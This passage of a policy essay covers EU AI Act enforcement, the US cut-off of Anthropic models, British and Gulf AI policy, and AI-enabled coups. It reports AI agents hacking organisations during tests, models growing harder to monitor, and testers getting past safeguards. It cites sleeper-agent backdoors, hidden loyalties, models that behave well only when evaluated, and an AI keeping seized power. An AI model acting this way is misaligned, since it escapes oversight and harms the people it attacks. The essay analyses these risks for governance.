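Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties. National authorities enforce the Act for most other AI systems, although the Commission also supervises products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the service. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts this central enforcement with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce slowly and unevenly. Member states still have some influence. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, a national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer. A panel of 60 independent scientists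 can issue an alert by majority vote, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act.

The Commission can escalate in three steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are insufficient, it can test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary.
3. It can require a developer to fix a breach or reduce a risk. In extreme cases, it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

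At the third step, a company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of going further. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. He puts the limit for withholding information at 1 per cent, but the Future of Life Institute reads the Act as applying the 3 per cent limit to that too.

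These powers are broader on paper than any American agency's, but they have two main limits. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission will usually act after the release. The AI Office is also part of the Commission rather than an independent regulator, and the Commission negotiates trade with Washington. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, notes that the Commission's recent antitrust fines on American technology companies had already annoyed President Trump. The officials who decide whether to fine OpenAI therefore work for leaders who would have to deal with his response.

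### The exclusion of national security

The Act leaves national security to the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces the exclusion, which covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells the same model to banks and to an army still has to meet its civilian duties, but the Act does not regulate a version that only the army uses.

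According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, negotiators added this wording in the last stage of talks, and it will be hard to separate national security from ordinary public security. If a police force used a model to search for terrorist suspects among people with no criminal record, a government could call this national security and escape the Act, while a civil liberties group could argue that it is policing and that the Act should apply.

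Because of the exclusion, the EU could not settle a European dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI company. If Mistral refused to let the ministry use a model for autonomous weapons, French law and the contract would decide the matter, and the EU's AI Office would have no role.

### How France and Germany protected their companies

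The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had to extend it to general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2023, with the talks nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for such models. They proposed that developers write their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

France had Mistral, then about seven months old, whose advisers included Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which had just announced more than $500 million in funding from backers that included large German companies. Both governments argued that heavy obligations would stop European firms from catching up with American ones. The European Parliament's negotiators opposed the proposal so strongly that they broke off a meeting.

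The EU's voting rules gave France, Germany and Italy considerable power. Laws of this kind need the support of 55 per cent of member states representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four states can block a law if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population, and these three have about 47 per cent between them, so they needed only one more government to join them.

In December 2023, they accepted a compromise. The strictest duties would apply only to the most capable models, companies could show compliance by following a code of practice, and open models below that level would be exempt from most of the documentation requirements. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce. The member states approved the text unanimously in February 2024.

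France and Germany wanted weaker rules largely to protect their companies and the industry they hoped to build. The EU's institutions determined how far the rules were weakened. If either government could have legislated alone, it would probably have left these models to self-regulation.

The companies did not catch up. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024, and Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says that Mistral has "fallen far behind". The Act is probably not the main cause, since the Commission could not enforce this part of it until August 2026. Geiping blames a shortage of large data centres and electricity.

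### What the Commission has done with its powers

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacks by their own AI systems just before enforcement of the Act began. In July 2026, OpenAI said that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reported that Claude models had hacked into three organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

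The European Commission initially took a gentle approach to enforcing the AI Act. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. The Commission also added 38 people to the AI Office. Pour Demain, a think tank, had recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

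The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the informal discussions. In the other set, the AI Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release.

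On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order". He warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms had received binding requests, according to *KI-Angriffe* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查* (IT之家) reports that the AI Office had found the two American companies' voluntary explanations insufficient.

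By late November, the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to move beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for enough staff to check those declarations. The Commission had announced no fine or withdrawal over the incidents by then.

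It is too early to call this weakness. Christoph notes that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, although it opened several cases quickly. A different worry, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, is that companies volunteer less information once a government can overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed Brussels voluntarily in July, but by October the AI Office had to make formal demands to learn enough. This fits the model's prediction, but the Commission may have had harder questions by then.

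The EU also has much less control over training than over release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act applies to models that a developer places on the EU market. If a model attacks a French company from a laboratory in California before it goes on sale in Europe, the developer could argue that the Act does not yet apply. The Commission could answer that a developer with other models on sale there has to manage these risks throughout development.

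The EU's control is strongest over how AI is used. On 2 December, it banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). That is more than twice the maximum fine for a developer that fails to control a model capable of mass harm.

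### Europe's "kill switch"

The June suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models showed Europeans that another government could cut off their access without consulting them. According to InformatiqueNews' *Claude Fable 5*, the EU had just obtained access to Mythos after weeks of talks with Anthropic. Lutnick's letter ended that access. The French AI and digital council called the episode a "kill switch", which it defines as the immediate and controlled deactivation of all or part of a digital service.

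Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported similar responses from politicians who otherwise agree on little. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate for the French presidency, called for France to rebuild its technological power. Benjamin Haddad, the French minister for Europe, said that Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others controlled. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, said he wanted Fable back and asked for faster work on Dutch models. The European Commission said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", but it had no power to reverse the order.

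The Commerce Department needed only a letter to cut off Europeans' access to a model, and a European hospital that loses a model has the same problem whatever the motive. Nick Reiners thinks Europe's fear of a "kill switch" is overblown. In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026), he argues that the administration reacted hastily to a reported security flaw with the only tool it had, and that it could coerce Europe without shutting off some of America's most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, since the letter also cut off Canadians and Japanese.

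Reiners also reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, asked Washington for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it. In late June, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, after France obtained informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls.

### What would AI sovereignty require?

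After the suspension, more governments began to talk about AI sovereignty, which broadly means not relying on a supplier that someone else can cut off. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy says sovereignty requires only the ability to keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, not self-sufficiency. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* shows that researchers disagree sharply about how to achieve it.

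Some want Europe to build its own frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich calls for an "Airbus moment", after the aircraft maker that European governments created to compete with Boeing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match Mythos even with more money. He would instead secure access to frontier models through contracts tied to data centre investment, backed by credible trade threats.

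Röttger's doubts are reasonable, but a contract with an American company would not have helped in June. Anthropic already had European customers and had to cut them off. Europe would need a promise from the US government, which Viola failed to get, and a way to penalize the US for breaking it. Europe's strongest leverage is probably ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses their export. Withholding the machines would hurt ASML and soon Europe's own chip supply, so Washington might not believe a threat to do it.

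The French council warns, in Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, that hosting models in Europe does not necessarily prevent an American software cut-off. A European company is safer with an open model that it has downloaded. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that governments turning away from the United States will build on them. Those governments would still depend on the developers for new versions, and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights.

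Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* finds that European businesses still tend to choose performance over sovereignty, and the EU depends on outside suppliers for more than 80 per cent of its key digital products and services. Even projects sold as sovereign often use American technology. For example, the French defence company Thales is building a German cloud with Google. The Commission can tell a developer to leave Europe, but it has no comparable power to make European businesses buy less capable models.

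### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Britain can pass laws more easily than almost any other democracy because a bill needs only the governing party's agreement. The House of Lords can generally delay a bill for about a year but cannot stop it, and by convention it does not block manifesto promises. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the party won the July 2024 election with a majority of more than 170 seats. More than two years later, Parliament had not passed a law containing those rules.

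The British government had the votes to pass the law but apparently changed its mind, so veto players cannot explain why the law was not passed. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. In February 2025, weeks after Trump returned to office, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with his administration. That month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris.

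Ministers also wanted American investment. In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a technology agreement, and American companies promised to spend £31 billion in Britain. The US government suspended work on the agreement in December, partly over British food standards and Britain's tax on digital services. British ministers could reasonably expect a law aimed at a few American AI companies to cause similar trouble.

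A domestic dispute over copyright was also an obstacle. In spring 2025, the Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The government eventually passed the bill without that requirement, but musicians and writers had made AI legislation politically unpleasant. Kyle then planned a broader bill covering copyright as well as safety, which gave more people a reason to object.

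The government also has a more principled case for waiting. Companies already let British experts test their models, and a law could make them less cooperative, with lawyers checking every answer. Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer that disliked British rules might launch there late or not at all.

The EU has not suffered the consequences these arguments predict, which weakens them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice and still sell in Europe. British ministers could reply that their much smaller market would give them less leverage.

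### What the AI Security Institute can do

Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. In 2025, the institute reported an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget was roughly eight times what Congress had set aside for CAISI, the American testing office.

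The money pays for expertise, but companies decide what the institute can examine. At a summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute that access. By the end of 2024, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch. The institute had tested more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

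According to the same report, its testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested, although this was becoming harder. One model took about ten minutes of expert work, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours.

Some of these findings led companies to change their safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that British and American testers had found a way around its safeguards serious enough that it restructured them instead of fixing only that flaw. It had given the testers early versions of the safeguards and other information that customers don't see. OpenAI also said it strengthened its protections against biological misuse after the British team reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

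This partly contradicts the prediction that experts who cannot block a company's decision seldom change it. The institute's experts changed how companies protected their models, because no company wants safeguards that fail. But the institute is not known to have persuaded any company to abandon a release. If a company accepted a risk that the institute thought too high, the institute could only tell ministers or the public, and it might lose access to the next model if it issued a public warning.

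The arrangement also depends on Washington. Lutnick's letter made no exception for allied governments, so as written it applied to British officials as well as companies. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals testing it when a foreign government turned it off. A British law requiring access to models would not have solved this, because Anthropic would have had to break American law to comply.

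Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed Britain's high energy costs and its focus on safety rather than capability. His point about capability is fair, but doing less work on safety probably wouldn't have kept Fable running in London.

### Who decides in the Gulf?

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, members of the ruling families run the main AI investors and companies, and no parliament can block their spending. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, and MGX, an investment fund that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024. He also chairs the council that directs Abu Dhabi's AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs the Public Investment Fund, which manages more than $900 billion, and Humain, the AI company that the fund launched in May 2025.

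An American president who wanted a public AI project of this size would need money from Congress, and the Commission would need member states to agree on a budget. A Gulf ruler can approve the investment, find the land, connect the power station and require state bodies to buy the result. He can also change course quickly. In late 2023, G42's chief executive said the company was cutting ties to Chinese hardware suppliers because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported.

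Gulf funds have bought minority stakes in several of the leading laboratories. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI. No investor of this kind is known to have chosen what a laboratory trained. But in a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would seek Gulf money and acknowledged that the prospect of further investment could give such investors soft power over the company. That influence did not extend to the US government. When Lutnick suspended Fable, MGX was not exempt as a shareholder, because it too was foreign.

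Both countries have also trained their own models, including Falcon and K2 Think in the UAE and ALLaM in Saudi Arabia. Foreign governments cannot switch off a model that a country has built and runs itself. None of the Emirati or Saudi models has matched the best American or Chinese ones, which suggests that money and authority are not enough to create a frontier laboratory, at least not quickly.

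### What the chips cost besides money

Since 2023, companies have needed an American licence to ship the best AI chips to the Gulf. The Biden administration worried that China might obtain them there or use them remotely. Trump was more willing to allow sales. When he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus there that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. The Emirati company G42 would build the first part, called Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

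Washington wanted several things in return:

- The UAE would finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home.
- It would bring its security rules closer to American ones and prevent anyone from diverting the technology.
- American companies would operate data centres on the campus and sell cloud services from them.

A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but its announcement did not license any chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. G42's limit was about a third of its annual share under the reported agreement. Humain's chief executive had also promised not to buy equipment from Huawei.

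The rulers were negotiating with a president whose family had business interests in the region. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2026 that, days before Trump's second inauguration, investors backed by Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The company denied any connection with the chip decisions, and nobody has shown one. But rulers who control both a state and its investments can make offers that a British minister cannot.

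A country that hosts AI chips has some power over them. Its police can enter the building and its utility can cut the electricity, and Nvidia says its chips contain no remote kill switch. But the laboratory still controls any model it does not hand over. Newer chips also outperform the installed ones within a few years, and the US government can refuse to license replacements. The Gulf states therefore have to stay on good terms with the United States even after they have paid for their chips.

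American critics worry about the opposite danger, that Washington will become dependent on the Gulf. If American laboratories come to need Abu Dhabi's electricity to run their models, its rulers will be able to use that need to bargain over other issues as well as chip shipments. The requirement to finance equally large data centres in the United States reduces this risk but does not remove it.

### Institutions or dependence?

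The June suspension is close to a natural experiment, because one order affected all these states on the same evening. They all lost access to Fable, whether they had an elected parliament, an AI law or a ruling prince. The power to switch off an American model therefore comes from where the laboratory is, and none of these states could keep Fable running because they depended on an American laboratory.

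The EU has binding rules for frontier models and Britain does not. Both rely on the same American companies and worry about the same president, so dependence is a poor explanation for the difference. Timing explains part of the difference, since the EU finished its Act while Joe Biden was president and Britain was still planning a bill when Trump returned. Institutions then preserved it, because a few British ministers could drop a promise without a vote, while the Commission needed the member states and the Parliament to set aside the Act.

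The EU can still retreat from its rules, and somewhat faster than Tsebelis's theory might suggest. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Negotiators agreed within months, while the Act itself had taken more than three years to pass. Some of those duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. But the delay did not affect the rules for frontier models, and the Commission gained its powers over those models on schedule.

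In the Gulf, institutions mostly explain how quickly states can act. In Abu Dhabi, one family could turn G42 away from Chinese suppliers and commit billions of dollars to new data centres without asking a legislature. The emirate dropped the Chinese suppliers to get American chips, so its dependence on those chips explains the direction it took. China's leaders face no elected parliament either, but they can control much more because China has leading laboratories on its own territory.

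Britain only partly fits this group because it has part of a leading laboratory. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where it was founded, but Google bought it in 2014, before Britain had a law that lets ministers block takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. Parliament could pass a law imposing duties on its London researchers, but Google could respond by moving them and training its models elsewhere. Ministers would have to decide whether the law was worth that risk.

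## Could institutions stop a leader who used AI to seize power?

A court ruling or an election result stops a leader only if soldiers, police and officials act on it. In an established democracy most of them probably would, and a leader who wanted to keep power illegally could not easily manage without them. AI could change this, because software that carries out a leader's orders might not refuse an illegal one.

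### Why rulers need people who can refuse

O'Keefe et al. (2025), in the *Fordham Law Review*, point out that an elected head of state who wanted to become a dictator would need the military, the police and the bureaucracy to cooperate. The people in those institutions can refuse. Workers elsewhere can also resist, which makes an economy less valuable to whoever seizes it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tested this check on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out and that he had not done it. The 190 legislators who got inside voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied within hours. The legislature could use its legal right to overrule him only because the soldiers did not stop it from meeting.

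Refusing orders is dangerous if everyone else obeys, so each soldier has to guess what the others will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using 300 hours of interviews and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Plotters therefore gain more from looking certain to win than from popularity or firepower. Australian Outlook reports that Singh calls this "making a fact", or bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides. He also found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeeded more often.

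An invented example shows how much a commander's decision can depend on whether the leader is expected to win. Suppose that ending up on the losing side means a loss of 10 for the commander, and that taking part in an illegal seizure of power adds a loss of 2 from guilt. If the commander believes the leader will succeed with probability p, the expected loss is 2 + 10(1 − p) from obeying and 10p from refusing. Obeying has the smaller expected loss when p exceeds 0.6, so a commander who thinks the order is wrong will still obey if the leader's chances look better than 60 per cent.

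The failure rate of past coups is a poor measure of how well governments defend themselves. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate near one half mostly reflects how much risk they accept. If he is right, a technology that made coups easier might at first lead to more attempts, with little change in how often they succeed.

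Rulers have long protected themselves from their armies by creating presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), which studied security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had such forces. But creating a new force could anger regular soldiers enough to provoke an attempt, and fighting between the forces could turn a coup into a civil war. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) found that measures against coups, such as promoting officers for loyalty, also tend to make armies fight worse.

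Most of this research concerns officers who overthrow a government. A president who already commands the army has an advantage because his orders look lawful and commanders expect one another to follow them. Rival forces that answer to him would protect him even if he violated the constitution.

### How AI could weaken the check

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one person, systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest models.

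A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. Suppose ten equally strong military units decide the outcome, the leader needs six of them, and each commander is as likely to obey as to refuse. The leader then succeeds about 38 per cent of the time. If loyal AI runs four of the units, he needs only two of the six remaining commanders, and his chance of success rises to 89 per cent. Commanders who estimate the odds this way, and who obey only if the leader's chance of success is above 60 per cent, would all refuse in the first case and all obey in the second. So a leader might not have to automate even half of an army. Loyal AI could also be good at fighting, which would spare him the choice Talmadge describes between an obedient army and an effective one.

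Hidden loyalties would matter most in a model that a government buys. A chief executive or a few employees could secretly train a model to serve them, and if that model helped build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. An army or ministry that used the model would then depend on people nobody had elected. This risk has some experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to misbehave when a particular cue appeared in their input, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

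Exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous even if the software were not built to be loyal to anyone. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a laboratory's internal models may be far ahead of anything it sells. A few people could then use them for strategy, cyber operations or weapons design before courts, legislators or competitors had anything comparable.

AI could also remove the legal penalties that deter human officials. O'Keefe et al. imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the law applies only to a "person", the state may be immune, and the medical staff were deceived. O'Keefe et al. call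 systems that would break the law whenever doing so helped the person they serve "AI henchmen".

### A slower loss of control

Citizens could also lose control of their government without anyone planning a coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on skilled workers has a reason to educate them, and one that recruits its army from the population cannot treat that population too badly. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services.

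AI could weaken these ties one at a time. If AI does most of the work, taxes come mainly from AI companies' profits. If it runs surveillance and policing, officials can stop a protest before it grows. It might also draft and interpret laws so complex that citizens need AI to understand them. Governments would have ordinary reasons to accept each change, such as lower costs, less corruption and competition with other states. People might keep voting and even live better, but their votes would have less effect on what the state did.

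The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia, where rulers have spent oil money on their citizens but still given them little say. The Saudi case is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. A state that stops needing its citizens' taxes does not necessarily stop answering to them, since Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needed its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers, and AI might replace them in those roles too.

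*Position* proposes a tax on AI use, charged per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. It argues that governments should pass the tax soon, while they still have reason to care about citizens. But a government that relied on this tax would depend on AI companies much as an oil state depends on oil. The tax would help more if the law sent the money directly to citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because data centres need electricity, chips and political consent, which a society in serious trouble may fail to supply. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the economy, culture and the state may not correct one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend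 some of that profit persuading politicians to allow it.

### What could still stop a leader

Today's AI systems are too unreliable to replace an army or a civil service, though AI companies and armies are working to make them more reliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests were hardly under their developer's control, and a leader planning something illegal would need much better control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong adds that the leader would have to trust AI to seize power for him when he could no longer easily use people to control it. The AI might then keep the power for itself. This risk should deter a careful leader, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway.

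Rival centres of power are a better safeguard in some countries than in others. American governors normally command their states' National Guard units, and states run elections, so a president trying to seize power would have to overcome many people he did not appoint. But he can take command of the Guard in some circumstances. If all these bodies relied on the same AI model, a hidden loyalty in it could affect them all at once.

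Having many competing AI models makes it easier to stop a leader if his opponents can use ones about as good as his. In 2026 the leading American companies' models were close enough in ability to make that plausible. But a government can still choose obedient AI for its own use, and officials can restrict who else gets a new model, as they did with Mythos and GPT-5.6.

Courts and elections depend on people obeying the result. Posner and Vermeule think presidents are restrained mainly by their need for public support, and a leader with a loyal automated police force would need less of that support. Elections are most useful before a leader has such a force, while voters can still remove someone who is buying one or dismissing the officials who object to it.

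### Remedies and who would have to adopt them

| Remedy | Who would have to adopt it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI that refuses illegal orders | Congress, by attaching conditions to funding; developers | A leader may be able to change the law |
| Access to the strongest models for legislatures and courts | Legislatures, courts and developers | More people could leak or misuse the models |
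| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Developers, or a legislature that compels them | Auditors cannot prove that none exist |
| Limits on how much military AI one person can direct | Congress and the Pentagon | Rival states may not accept similar limits |

**Law-following AI.** O'Keefe et al. propose giving AI systems legal duties without legal rights, so that the law could require a system to refuse an illegal order, as a soldier must. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for a parallel to this status in Spanish law. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* explains that law is easier to build into AI systems than morality because it comes from a limited set of written sources, it is usually more precise, and courts can settle what it means.

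O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they have passed a specified test. They would apply the requirement to prosecution, surveillance, policing and prisons, but perhaps not to harmless work such as writing leaflets for national parks. A president could veto such a condition but could not fund a large new AI workforce without Congress. The main difficulty is testing, because a model might obey the law only when it detects an evaluation, or ignore the law when given a secret phrase.

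A simpler rule would ban AI agents from government altogether. O'Keefe et al. doubt that the ban would last, because agencies would lose real benefits, might need AI to supervise private AI, and would face foreign governments that used it freely.

Law-following AI offers much less protection once a leader controls the legislature. In March 1933, the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. An AI that followed the law as enacted might have obeyed him from then on, while a human official could still have resigned or leaked information. Law-following AI also would not stop a leader from seizing power gradually, since each step may be legal.

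**Shared access.** If the executive uses AI to write thousands of pages of rules or legal arguments, legislators and judges will need comparable tools to check them. Trump's June 2026 order instead arranges early access for the government and its trusted partners. Congress could buy access for its own staff without anyone's permission if developers would sell it. Legislators don't need models that can attack foreign networks to check a president's claims, so they could leave the most dangerous versions with a few supervised specialists.

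In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four auditing teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Auditors of government AI would therefore need access that companies now grant voluntarily. A skilled insider could also hide a model's loyalty better than an experimenter who wants a fair test.

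In Peterson's model, a new executive can learn what an inherited AI review will approve. An executive who wants to use a regulatory agency to harass opponents can then revise a proposal until it passes. In an ordinary agency, he would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might leak the plan. Once checks deter the most blatant abuses, making the review criteria more uniform and easier to audit can increase the danger, because it also makes them easier to learn. This result comes from theory, not data, but it is a good reason to keep some human reviewers whose judgment nobody can test in advance.

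Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Emil Michael's complaint that the Pentagon had relied too heavily on one AI producer supports the first proposal, though he was worried about supply rather than coups. Congress could write both rules into the annual defence bill. But dividing command can slow an army in war, so generals would have a defensible reason to resist, and a president could ask for exceptions in a crisis.

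These remedies require a legislature or court independent enough to insist on them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes wider checks and balances among citizens, states, companies and AI systems, but only for liberal democracies. In China, a law-following AI system would follow laws that the Communist Party can rewrite.

### Should software be able to refuse an elected commander?

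The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on the grounds that nobody elected the company, and that objection applies equally to a model that can refuse orders. Orders in war are often legally uncertain, and soldiers generally have to presume that an order is lawful unless it is clearly criminal. Software that refused in doubtful cases would be less obedient than a soldier. It would also refuse everywhere at once, so every copy of a model might make the same mistake, whereas a thousand officers probably would not. An enemy could also try to trigger the refusal. The D.C. Circuit has already accepted that built-in restrictions can make a supplier a security risk.

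Another objection is constitutional. The president interprets the law for the executive branch, so an AI system that acts on a different interpretation arguably takes over part of his role. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good answers to this objection, but they treat the question as open because the current Supreme Court is sympathetic to executive power.

Supporters can reply that elected leaders have never had the authority to give illegal orders. If Congress defines the limits, elected officials are still in charge, unlike when a company imposes its own policy. Anthropic, for example, refused some uses that the Pentagon considered legal. A law-following model would in principle allow "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's phrase, though the two sides would still argue about who decides what is lawful.

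The objection about doubtful orders is strong enough that the system should probably refuse only orders to commit a short list of plain crimes, such as killing political opponents or using force to stop a legislature from meeting. In less clear cases, it could pause and require a named officer to confirm the order, so that a person would still make the decision and be personally liable for it. A president who could choose that officer freely would soon find an obedient one, so the Senate or the courts would need some say over who held the job.
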